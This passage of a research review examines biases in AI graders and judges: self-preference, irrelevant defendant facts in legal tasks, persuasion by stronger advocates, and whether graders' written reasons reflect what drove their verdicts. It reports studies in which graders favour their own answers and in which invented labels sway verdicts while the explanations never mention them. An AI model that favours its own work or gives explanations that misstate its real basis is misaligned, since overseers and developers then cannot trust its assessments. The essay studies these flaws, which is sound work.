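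As a baseline, Yang and colleagues measured how often each model chose a given answer when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Yet Sonnet was more lenient with its own code in the LiveCodeBench test, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task and format as well as the model.

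### Marking a question the grader could not answer

A grader that cannot answer a question will probably mark answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier research mistook this problem for self-preference. That research measured how often a model chose its own answer when a rival's was better. The model had already done badly on these questions, so it may have been guessing when it chose.

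To separate the two explanations, they kept the rival's better answer and replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer:

excess self-preference = P(grader prefers its own wrong answer) − P(grader prefers another model's wrong answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers a 35.2% chance, a difference of 0.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

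Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier papers. Only 51% of the results remained statistically significant, and the measured self-preference fell by about 90% on average. That average is a little misleading because it includes reductions of more than 100%, where the grader favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference. On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23.3 points.

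The ratio of 20 for GPT-5 is open to the same objection. Its numerator covers only tests that GPT-5 had failed, whereas GPT-5 had passed most of the tests that the other models failed. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still 7.1 times as likely to pass its own code as that of the related model GPT-oss-120B. The ratio was 5.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code and 12.3 for Qwen3-235B's. Each comparison had only 209 to 247 shared failures, but even the lowest confidence limit was about 3. On HealthBench, the ratios after the same check were between 1.30 and 1.46.

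This largely meets the objection for GPT-5. For the other graders, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how accurately all 12 graders had judged them. This check is weaker because a problem that is easy for most graders can still be hard for one. Even so, it lowered GPT-oss-120B's ratio from 5.97 to 1.1 in one group and 2.0 in another, neither clearly above 1.

The stricter check still leaves another explanation. When GPT-5 reviews its own faulty code, it may misread the problem the same way it did when writing the code, and it would then pass identical code from any other source. Another model's code may fail the same test because of a different bug, which GPT-5 can spot. Under the legal test, GPT-5 would then be failing to apply the criterion, not relying on authorship, although it would gain the same undeserved marks. Roytburg and colleagues examined this for older models by using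 only replacement answers that contained the same mistake as the grader's own. The results were similar but less precise.

### Recognition, familiarity or a label?

In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that the better a grader was at recognising its own news summaries, the more it favoured them. This self-preference disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues compared how often graders favoured their own losing summaries with how often they favoured other models' losing summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the other models' summaries more, by 18 to 23 points. However, the summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better written.

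Pombal and colleagues found some evidence that graders favour their own writing because they recognise it. They asked nine graders whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for code that a grader recognised as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not recognise. On IFEval the two figures were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. Causation might also run the other way, since a grader may guess that it wrote some code because it thinks the code is correct.

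A grader could also prefer familiar text without recognising the author. Language models assign a probability to each word or part of a word in a text, so researchers can measure how predictable the text is to a particular grader. Awuni and colleagues found that graders gave the words in answers from their own model family about twice the probability, on average, of those in answers from another family. Adjusting for this reduced their estimate of family preference by 61%, though they don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference. Pombal and colleagues' results are evidence against this explanation, since the ratio on LiveCodeBench was still 1.48 among the answers most predictable to the grader.

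Labels allow a cleaner test because an experimenter can change the stated author without changing the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, also removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a list of 200. The models repeated this 30 times, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7.

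Without labels, seven of the ten graders gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness, and excluded two graders that gave almost everything the same score, no overall self-preference remained.

They then labelled each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The first label raised the average score by 0.43 points, whoever had actually made the selection, and all ten graders gave higher scores with it. Most of them scored work labelled as their own higher than they had without a label, and work labelled as another model's lower.

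The effect was smaller for research proposals. Labelling a proposal as the grader's own raised its overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12.

Naming the author of every answer did not have this effect in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, where average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This may be because a model does not connect a product name with itself, whereas Chae and colleagues told the model outright that the work was its own.

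### Panels, rewriting and disguise

Withholding the author's identity from the grader has no downside and prevents the label effect. But this precaution is not enough, because graders in the medical and coding studies favoured their own answers when the answers were anonymous.

A panel of graders can outvote a member that favours its own work. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five graders, one from each model family. The ratio fell from 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's code and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On IFEval the changes were small, and none was significant on its own.

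In those panels, the model that wrote an answer still had a vote on it. A stricter rule, like recusal in court, would exclude a grader when its own family wrote the answer. Different answers would then face different panels, so the auditor would have to adjust for each grader's general strictness. If GPT-5 were the strictest grader, for example, its own answers would benefit from its absence. Awuni and colleagues found that panel make-up changed 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight.

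A panel may add less than its size suggests, because its members often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine graders from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The panel did only as well as its best member, or slightly worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing families did not make graders' errors independent when they all received the same prompt. These results concern accuracy in general. A panel may still be useful against self-preference, since graders from other families are less likely to share a model's leniency towards its own work.

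Rewriting the answers in a common style also reduces this bias. Chen and colleagues measured how much more often a grader chose its own answers than a neutral panel chose them. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. With a humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining gap may come from the content of the answers. As with stripping out layout, the grader still needs the original text for any criterion about tone or wording.

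Mahbub and Feng disguised answers more lightly, by replacing words with synonyms or by paraphrasing. It is hard to tell how much this can reduce self-preference, because there may have been little to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline to Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension task, only one of three graders favoured its own wrong answers more than other models' wrong answers.

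Another option is to split up the judgement. Yang and colleagues asked the most biased graders to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

Ansari and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that rubric design does not effectively control self-preference. In their experiment, self-preference was almost the same without the rubric (1.26 places) as with it (1.22). But their rubric consisted of five broad scales, such as accuracy and clinical usefulness, and the graders did not have to follow their own scores when they ranked the answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about yes-or-no criteria. Pombal and colleagues used the same criteria in every grading format on IFEval, and found much weaker self-preference when graders checked one criterion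 at a time than when they compared two answers.

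## Do facts about the person being judged change the result?

A grader checking an answer about blood pressure usually knows nothing about who wrote it. But an essay may have a pupil's name on it, and a court file may give a defendant's age, wealth and ethnicity. Whether such facts are relevant depends on the decision. Researchers who tested judges for sympathy explain on The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, that judges have to consider a defendant's background when they pass sentence, though it has no bearing on a ruling of law.

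Court cases are therefore a good place to test a model, because the law often settles which facts count before the experiment begins.

### One appeal, two defendants

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was an army chief who had sent ammunition, fuel and other support to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing it was attacking civilians. The appeal depended on one question of law, whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime. Both sides agreed that if it did, he had to be acquitted.

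Each judge read about one of two defendants. The experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026) gives both versions:

| | Borislav Vuković | Ante Horvat |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Serbian | Croatian |
| After leaving the army | Chaired the United Serbia Party and advised the government on Serb victims of "Albanian persecution" | Vice-chaired a Croatian-Bosnian reconciliation commission |
| Defence brief | Expresses no regret | Expresses "deep regret at all bloodshed" |
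| Support for the armed group | Supplies, training and officers' pay | The same |

The researchers also varied the precedent. Some judges received an earlier decision that rejected the "specifically directed" requirement, which meant the conviction should stand. Others received one that included the requirement in its definition of aiding and abetting. This precedent was weaker because the definition had not determined the outcome of that case.

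The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o and got the opposite result. The model followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in Spamann and Klöhn's (2024) *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* That study compared 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools, and found that the judges were influenced by sympathy and the students by the law.

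GPT-4o took account of the precedent, which is legally relevant, and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, which is not. The judges appear to have done the reverse, but the evidence about them is weaker than the 45 percent suggests. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges in seven countries. These judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction only nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic defendant's (*p* = 0.06). The precedent made a difference of five or six points, which could easily be chance. The 299 include the American judges, so the gap between defendants was probably even smaller in the other six countries.

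Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they edited, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It still followed the precedent, and even when it mentioned the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant.

They don't regard this as a success. In a passage quoted by Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, they argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because a judge can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner made the same point in a 2026 lecture by asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

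That may be a fair worry about courts, but it is a poor objection to an AI grader, which has no authority to depart from its rubric when the result seems harsh. A grader gives a false pass if it passes an answer without the required dose because the writer seems conscientious.

The experiment changed the defendant's nationality, politics and remorse together, so it can't show whether a model would ignore each of them separately. It also used a single case, based on real decisions and published years before GPT-4o appeared. The model may have read about the case in training, although that would not easily explain why it followed whichever precedent it received. In a study of sentencing and social prestige, Liu (2026) altered vignettes from earlier research so that models could not recall them.

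### A perfect score in a road accident case

*Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran's follow-up, used a newer model, GPT-5, and a different case. People often quote its comparison of 100% for GPT-5 against 52% for federal judges. This doesn't show that the judges gave in to sympathy and the model did not, because the 52% doesn't measure the effect of sympathy.

The judges' decisions came from an experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2022). *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* asked 61 federal judges to decide which state's law governed a claim about a car accident. Some judges had to apply a firm rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. Others had a looser standard and had to choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which result the law supported and which party was more sympathetic.

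Sympathy had no detectable effect on these judges. The law had little effect either, and 52% is about what chance would produce with two states to choose from. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on a conflict-of-laws blog, Klerman and Spamann add that the judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs. Many judges who were supposed to apply the standard seem to have applied the older place-of-accident rule instead.

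The 52% is how often judges reached the result that the researchers considered legally correct. As Posner and Saran acknowledge in their paper, some of the "errors" may have been legitimate, because a loose standard gives judges room to disagree.

GPT-5, however, reached the correct result in every version of the case, so its verdict cannot have changed because one party was more likeable. But this was again only one case, and evidently an easy one for the model, whereas irrelevant facts are more likely to influence a close decision.

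### Sixty-five facts and 1,100 cases

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested many more facts and found widespread effects. Its benchmark, JudiFair, uses 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and a list of 65 facts that should not normally affect the sentence. Some describe the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity and wealth. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online.

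Each fact can take two or more values, for a total of 161. The researchers found the sentence in each judgment that stated the fact, replaced it with each alternative, and left the rest unchanged. This gave 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 versions. The models then assigned a prison term to each version separately, so they could not compare versions.

A fact can be irrelevant to one crime and relevant to another, so Hu and colleagues excluded some crimes when testing certain facts. When they tested occupation, for example, they left out cases of accepting bribes, because the defendant's job may be part of what makes the conduct criminal. If they had included those cases, they could have counted a correct application of the law as bias.

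Their first measure, inconsistency, is a weighted flip rate:

inconsistency = Σ (*wₗ* × *pₗ*) ÷ Σ *wₗ*

Here *pₗ* is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when fact *l* changes, and *wₗ* is the number of usable cases for that fact. Suppose changing the defendant's sex alters the sentence in 20% of 1,000 cases, and changing whether the trial was broadcast alters it in 10% of 500. The inconsistency is then (200 + 50) ÷ 1,500, or about 17%.

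Across 15 models at temperature zero, the average was over 15%, and Hu and colleagues put the share of affected judgments at around 18%. This is not an estimate of bias, because the formula does not subtract variation between identical reruns and counts one extra month the same as ten extra years. A fact with many possible values also has more chances to produce a change.

The second measure looks for changes in a consistent direction. In simplified form, the regression for each fact is:

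ln(sentence in months + 1) = *γ* + *α* × altered fact + case effect + error

The case effect accounts for everything that stays the same between versions of one judgment, such as the seriousness of the crime, so *α* measures the average effect of the altered fact. Because the equation uses logarithms, *α* is roughly a proportional change. If *α* were 0.05 for defendants from rural areas, the model would give them sentences about 5% longer, or three extra months on a five-year term.

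For each fact, one value serves as the point of comparison, which leaves 161 − 65 = 96 effects to test. About five would have a *p*-value below 0.05 even if no fact mattered. Hu and colleagues therefore calculated how likely each model's number of significant results was to arise by chance. Ten or more, for example, would occur about 2% of the time if the tests were independent. The tests reuse the same cases, so they aren't fully independent and that probability is approximate.

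For 14 of the 15 models, the number of significant effects was too high to be explained by chance. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age did in only one. Models generally treated women more leniently where the defendant's sex mattered. They tended to give longer sentences to people registered in rural areas where household registration mattered. Earlier research had found both patterns in human judges' decisions.

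These counts show that the effects are common, but give little indication of their size. With hundreds of matched cases, a shift of a few percent can be statistically significant. The models were also poor at sentencing in general. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so an average that high means many were far too long.

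Hu and colleagues also tested whether a model's errors were larger for some groups than others, which they call imbalanced inaccuracy. This can differ from bias. If the real sentence is 150 months for everyone and a model gives men 100 and women 200, it is biased against women but equally inaccurate for both. Fourteen of the 15 models had a significant problem on this measure too. But the measure takes real sentences as the standard, and those may contain the biases of the judges who imposed them.

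More accurate models tended to show more bias. One explanation is that a model learning from real judgments also learns the prejudices in them. Noise may also contribute, because a consistent bias is harder to detect when a model's sentencing is erratic. Raising the temperature reduced the number of significant effects, but probably by hiding the bias in noise rather than removing it.

Some of the strongest effects came from facts that work as proxies, such as the level of the court. Serious cases usually go to higher courts, so a model may have learned to associate a higher court with a longer sentence. But the model was already given the facts of the crime, so it didn't need a proxy.

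### Why the appeals and the sentences give different results

A small effect is harder to detect in a yes-or-no appeal than in a sentence measured in months. Suppose some fact makes a model slightly harsher. In a sentencing task, it might raise a 60-month term to 63 months, which the regression can detect. In an appeal, it might raise the chance of upholding a conviction from 96% to 98%, and a researcher would need more than 1,000 runs of each version to have a good chance of noticing.

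The sentences people impose are also easy to shift. In the seven-country study, Spamann and colleagues explained the sentencing task with an example sentence of 10, 25 or 40 years. Judges who saw a longer example tended to impose longer terms.

The two tasks also leave different amounts of room for judgement. The war-crimes appeal resembles grading on a narrow criterion, because the facts were agreed and a legal question decided the result. Choosing a prison term is closer to rating "overall quality" out of ten, because many answers are defensible. If this is the main reason for the difference in results, a grader applying a precise criterion should be less affected by personal facts than one giving an overall mark. It would not be immune, since a comment saying "correct code" influenced even graders with only one criterion.

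How the facts were presented may also matter. The descriptions of a remorseful general and an unrepentant nationalist were obvious attempts to attract or repel sympathy, and GPT-4o identified them as details to disregard. A model may be less likely to disregard a single word about household registration in the middle of a long judgment. JudiFair also tested dozens of facts across many cases, so it had far more opportunities to find an effect.

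The models and legal systems differed as well. Most of Hu and colleagues' models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering. Newer and larger models in their sample were no fairer, and a DeepSeek reasoning model did not do significantly better than the rest. These results are a reason to doubt that progress alone will solve the problem, but they don't show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would behave. The Chinese judgments may also contain patterns, such as harsher treatment of rural migrants, that have no counterpart in an international tribunal.

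Neither experiment can separate these explanations. A useful next step would be to ask one model first whether a defendant is guilty and then how long the sentence should be, using a fact that is irrelevant to both decisions. Asking GPT-5 to sentence Vuković and Horvat would prove little, because remorse is irrelevant to guilt but may properly reduce a sentence.

### When one side has the better advocate

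A party's choice of advocate is another fact that should not decide a case, but a judge has to consider the advocate's arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines how strongly the quality of advocacy affects AI judges.

*Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) uses 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Such cases have no agreed right answer. Four language models of varying ability acted as advocates and wrote arguments for each side. The researchers then gave other models the facts and one set of arguments per side, assigning the advocates at random. They did this 24,000 times, with 20 models or set-ups acting as judge.

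Sides were assigned at random, so the stronger advocate was as likely to get the weaker side as the stronger one. If advocacy made no difference, each advocate would win about half the time. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the best advocate faced the worst, the best won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on which model was judging.

These figures understate how much a party stands to gain. Suppose the stronger advocate wins a share *r* of its cases, and the two advocates appear equally often on each side. Then:

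average change in a party's chance of winning if the advocates swap sides = 2*r* − 1

If *r* is 58%, getting the better advocate raises a party's chance of winning by an average of 16 percentage points. The increase is 42 points at 71% and 80 points at 90%. An effect of that size would be material under almost any legal threshold, provided the judge should have ignored the quality of the advocacy.

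An advocate's skill can often affect the result legitimately. A fair hearing requires the judge to be open to persuasion, and if one advocate finds a precedent that the other missed, a judge who decides the case on that precedent has responded to the merits of the case. Suttle and Lillis accept this, but argue that a judge should be persuadable without simply siding with the more skilful advocate.

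Under the legal test, a judge must consider the content of an argument, because the parties are entitled to an answer to it, and must disregard the advocate's reputation and any eloquence that adds nothing to the content. Clarity falls somewhere in between, since a judge can hardly give weight to a point that the advocate hasn't made understandable.

The win rates combine all of these. An auditor could test the effect of style by rewriting one advocate's argument in plainer or more polished prose while keeping every authority and step of reasoning. The auditor could test the effect of content by removing one good point and leaving the rest of the wording unchanged.

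There is also no comparison with human judges, as Suttle acknowledges, and good advocates presumably influence them too. An AI judge that favours the stronger advocate 63% of the time might be either more or less independent than a human judge.

The same distinction applies to grant applications, where applicants argue their own case. If the criterion is whether the applicant has justified the budget, the grader should assess the quality of the justification. But a persuasive paragraph should not make up for a missing degree when the criterion is whether the applicant has the required qualification.

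### Putting a name on an essay

The courtroom results don't show how a grader would treat a pupil's name or first language. A defendant's history is part of the case, but ordinary marking criteria don't include the name at the top of an essay. A name is also much easier to change without changing anything else.

An AI grader's marks can agree closely with human marks even if facts about the student affect them. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes a study in which an AI regraded real exams in four law subjects. Its marks correlated highly with the professors', in some settings almost as highly as two sets of marks from the same professor grading an exam twice. But a small penalty on one group barely lowers a correlation. Suppose professors' marks have a standard deviation of ten points, and a grader copies them exactly except that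 it takes two points off the 20% of students whose names suggest a particular ethnicity. If those students are otherwise as good as the rest, the correlation is still above 0.99.

A direct test would have the AI grade each essay several times with different names attached, and also with no name. It should use many names for each group, because one name can suggest age, religion and social class as well as ethnicity. Comparing the named versions with the unnamed one shows whether the grader is penalising one group or favouring the other.

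Such a test can be small. If the difference in marks between two versions of an essay has a standard deviation of one mark, about 200 essays would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 marks. A shift that small would rarely matter to a pupil, but a shift of a full mark would change the grade of everyone within a mark of a boundary.

A pupil's first language needs two tests. The first adds a line such as "First language: Polish" and leaves the essay unchanged. A grammar criterion covers only the errors in the essay, so a grader that raises or lowers the mark because of the added line has relied on something irrelevant, unless it raises the mark because the rubric tells it to make allowances. The second test keeps any statement about language the same and changes the prose, for example by adding the errors with "a" and "the" that Polish speakers often make in English. The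 grader should then lower the marks for grammar but not those for historical knowledge.

An exam board can prevent the first problem by removing names and personal details before grading. But a pupil who writes about a grandmother's village reveals something about their background, and deleting it would change the essay. Errors typical of second-language writers also remain, and a grader could mark down the argument because of them without seeing a name.

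## Do a grader's stated reasons show what it relied on?

Many graders write a short explanation with each verdict, and reading it takes far less work than editing and regrading hundreds of answers. Zheng and colleagues named scale and explainability as the two key benefits of AI graders. Courts also begin with the reasons a decision-maker gave, but they have rules about which reasons count and when to doubt them.

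### Reasons given at the time and reasons found later

The leading American case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission accepted that they had bought honestly, openly and at a fair price. It still refused to let those shares convert into stock in the new company, because it believed courts had long barred people in a position of trust from profiting in this way.

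The Supreme Court found no such rule in the case law. The Commission also defended its order to the Court by citing its long experience of how much control managers have over a reorganisation. The justices accepted that the Commission could have acted on that ground, but it had not done so when it made the order, so they sent the case back.

An appeal court can uphold a lower court's correct judgment even if the judge gave the wrong reason. The US Supreme Court explained that an agency's order is different when it depends on a policy judgement that Congress left to the agency, because a court that supplied the missing reason would be making the agency's decision for it. Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the ruling only required the Commission "to use more words". He was partly right, because the Commission rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the Court upheld in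 1947.

The Court restated the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department decided to end a programme that protected from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In 2018 a new secretary wrote a memo with further reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) quotes the Court's rule that an agency may elaborate later on its original reasons "but may not provide new ones". The Court reasoned that this keeps agencies accountable and spares challengers from having to contest reasons that keep changing. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed and, according to the Federalist Society, thought the Court should have focused on the later memo, which in his view explained the decision reasonably.

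A reason given at the right time may still be a pretext, meaning an acceptable reason that hides the real one. Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) explains that in the census case, the Court rejected a rationale as contrived even though it was reasonable and reasonably explained. Only evidence of the Commerce Secretary's earlier conduct revealed the pretext. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reports Justice Alito's objection that courts have no authority to ask whether an official's stated reasons were "his real reasons".

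### Labels that move the verdict but not the explanation

A grader's explanation can come too late even when it arrives in the same reply. Language models write their text in order, so if the prompt asks for the verdict first, the written explanation cannot have contributed to it. *The Silent Judge* used a prompt of this kind. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two texts and then gave a reason, for 100 pairs of factual answers from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers added invented labels such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)", gave the other text the opposite label, and then swapped the two:

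shift = how often the grader chooses the first text when it has the 2025 label − how often it does so when the text has the 1950 label

GPT-4o's shift on the factual answers was 30 points (72% − 42%), so at least 30 of its 100 choices changed when the labels were swapped. Its shift on the stories was 16 points. Gemini's shifts were smaller, at 16 points on the factual answers and 4 on the stories, but attributing a story to a person instead of a language model moved its choices by 22 points. The study collected about 3,400 explanations, which cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness and never mentioned a label.

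*The Judge Who Never Admits*, a follow-up with six graders and more kinds of label, found a less uniform pattern. These are some of its results:

| Grader | Texts | Label | Shift (points) | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 2025 or 1950 | 71 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 37 | 46% |
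| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | 2025 or 1950 | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Factual answers | Black or white author | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | Factual answers | Black or white author | −3 | 46% |

Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date and still followed it. They also mentioned the author's ethnicity, although it had almost no net effect on their choices. Those mentions aren't necessarily false. Ethnicity may have changed individual choices in opposite directions, which would cancel out in the net effect, and a grader may mention a label only to dismiss it.

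Labels shifted the graders' judgments more for stories than for factual answers, but the graders' explanations mentioned them less often for stories. Across all graders and labels, the average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers, while only 2% of explanations for stories mentioned a label, compared with 10% for factual answers. The graders are now old and were prompted to pick the better text overall, so these figures may not hold for a current model checking one narrow criterion.

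Some reliance on the date is defensible, but a grader with a good reason to consider it should have given that reason.

Ye and colleagues had already found that graders' stated reasons revealed some biases but not others. The reasons included praise for citations, even fake ones. But telling a grader that an answer had been revised could affect the answer's score without the revision appearing in the grader's reasons.

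### When the explanation repeats the error

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether explanations change along with irrelevant cues. Five small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, made 1,000 comparisons between two summaries of the same document. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs, and each called more than 90 of them ties.

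The researchers first showed the summaries without labels, then with labels that attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program. Across the five graders, the share of comparisons in which summary 1 was chosen rose from 51% to 92%. When the labels were swapped, the graders still chose summary 1 in 86% of comparisons. Adding labels clearly affected the verdicts, but swapping them made only about six points' difference. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that the graders followed the labels, but a grader that did so would have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped.

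The study's evidence that explanations echo the labels is also weak. For comparisons where swapping the labels did not change the verdict, a program checked whether the explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the side the label favoured or of the other side. Mistral-7B had the highest score, about 0.43, and any score below 0.5 means that more explanations resembled the description of the other side.

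Padding gave a clearer result. Adding redundant text to one summary moved 4–11% of verdicts towards that summary, and 30–55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, for instance by describing the extra length as detail. Someone reading such an explanation would think the summary was thorough.

Tapwal and colleagues also collected verdicts under swapped labels and then revealed the true labels. The graders changed 76–85% of their verdicts, even though the summaries were the same and the graders had already explained their choices. They may have changed some verdicts just because they were asked again, which the study did not test separately.

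The proposed remedy is to have the grader first write notes on each criterion, with quotations, and then score from those notes alone. With this procedure, graders changed 5–22% of their verdicts after the reveal, and padding changed at most 2%. Much of this stability came from ties, which the graders declared in 82–94% of unlabelled comparisons. A tie was the right verdict for near-identical summaries, but this doesn't show whether the procedure helps when one answer is better. Telling graders to consider four criteria before deciding, without writing separate notes, made padding more effective, and it changed 9–14% of verdicts.

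### The same verdict for different reasons

A grader's explanation can also misdescribe the answer it scored, whether or not it reports what caused the verdict. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI graders and clinicians who both judged a medical answer incomplete had noticed the same omission. The graders were Llama 3.3-70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini. In 8,725 cases where both the grader and the clinician said "incomplete", their reasons matched fully in 24.6%, overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%.

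One case involved a question about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician thought the answer should have warned about weights falling on the abdomen. The grader's stated reason was that the answer lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make exercise unsafe. Both omissions could matter, so the grader's reason was not necessarily bad. But a developer who used it to improve the answer would have left the clinician's concern unaddressed.

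Some of the agreement on verdicts was probably due to chance. The graders were poor at separating complete answers from incomplete ones, scoring between 0.49 and 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the HealthBench portion of the data, 77% of the answers counted as incomplete, so a grader that called every answer incomplete would have agreed with 77% of the verdicts.

The percentages for matching reasons are less certain than they look. DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, one of the graders under test, to judge whether two reasons matched. For HealthBench, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1, which checked model answers against the physicians' criteria. The researchers also had no figure for how often two clinicians give the same reason, which may be well below 100%.

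Even so, the explanations were useful because they revealed a problem that the verdicts alone would not have. When a grader wrongly called an answer incomplete, the most common fault was requiring something the clinician considered optional. This accounted for 50–81% of such errors, depending on the rubric.

### What a reviewer can learn from an explanation

On one view, a grader's explanation is not evidence of what it relied on. *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, compares the problem to pretext, because nobody can be sure that the reason a model gives is the one that led to its output. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, argue that agencies must "show their work" and that current AI cannot give reasons in the sense the law requires, even when it reasons step by step. Public bodies already face this issue, and ChatGPT's rationales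 for cancelled humanities grants are one example.

The experiments support this view when an explanation doesn't mention the irrelevant feature. Suppose an irrelevant label decides 30% of a grader's verdicts. If the grader's explanations never mention labels, reading one leaves the chance that the label decided that verdict at 30%. Now suppose the explanations mention the label in half the cases where it was decisive and in a tenth of the others. Silence then lowers the chance to 19% (0.15 ÷ 0.78), and a mention raises it to 68% (0.15 ÷ 0.22). A mention is therefore a good reason to run a test, much as the reference to petitions in the Home Secretary's letters gave the court in *Venables* a starting point for its inquiry.

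But an explanation also contains claims about the answer, and a reviewer can check those without knowing anything about the grader. If a grader passes the blood-pressure answer on criterion 3 with the explanation that it "advises the patient to speak to their doctor", a reviewer who finds no such advice in the answer can correct the false pass, even though the cause of the error remains unknown.

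Checking the score rather than the stated reason works best for narrow criteria. If the criterion is whether an answer gives a correct starting dose, a reviewer can check the dose and uphold a correct pass even if the grader gave a bad reason, as an appeal court can with a lower court's judgment. A score for "overall quality" is more like an agency's policy judgement, because replacing the reason means making a new judgement. If the grader gives 7 out of 10 for "clarity and depth", the reviewer has little to check. The experiments with planted labels used this broader kind of question, where an explanation is easiest to write and hardest to disprove.

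A reviewer can also test a stated reason with a counterfactual edit. If the grader's stated reason for passing criterion 2 is the dose, changing the dose to a wrong one should reverse the verdict. Even if the verdict reverses, other features may have affected it too.

Asking the grader afterwards why it gave a mark is much less useful. A new run of the model has no memory of the original run, so it can only produce a plausible reason from the text it is given. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court would be wary of a reason given after the fact, even from an official.

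### Are human reasons any better?

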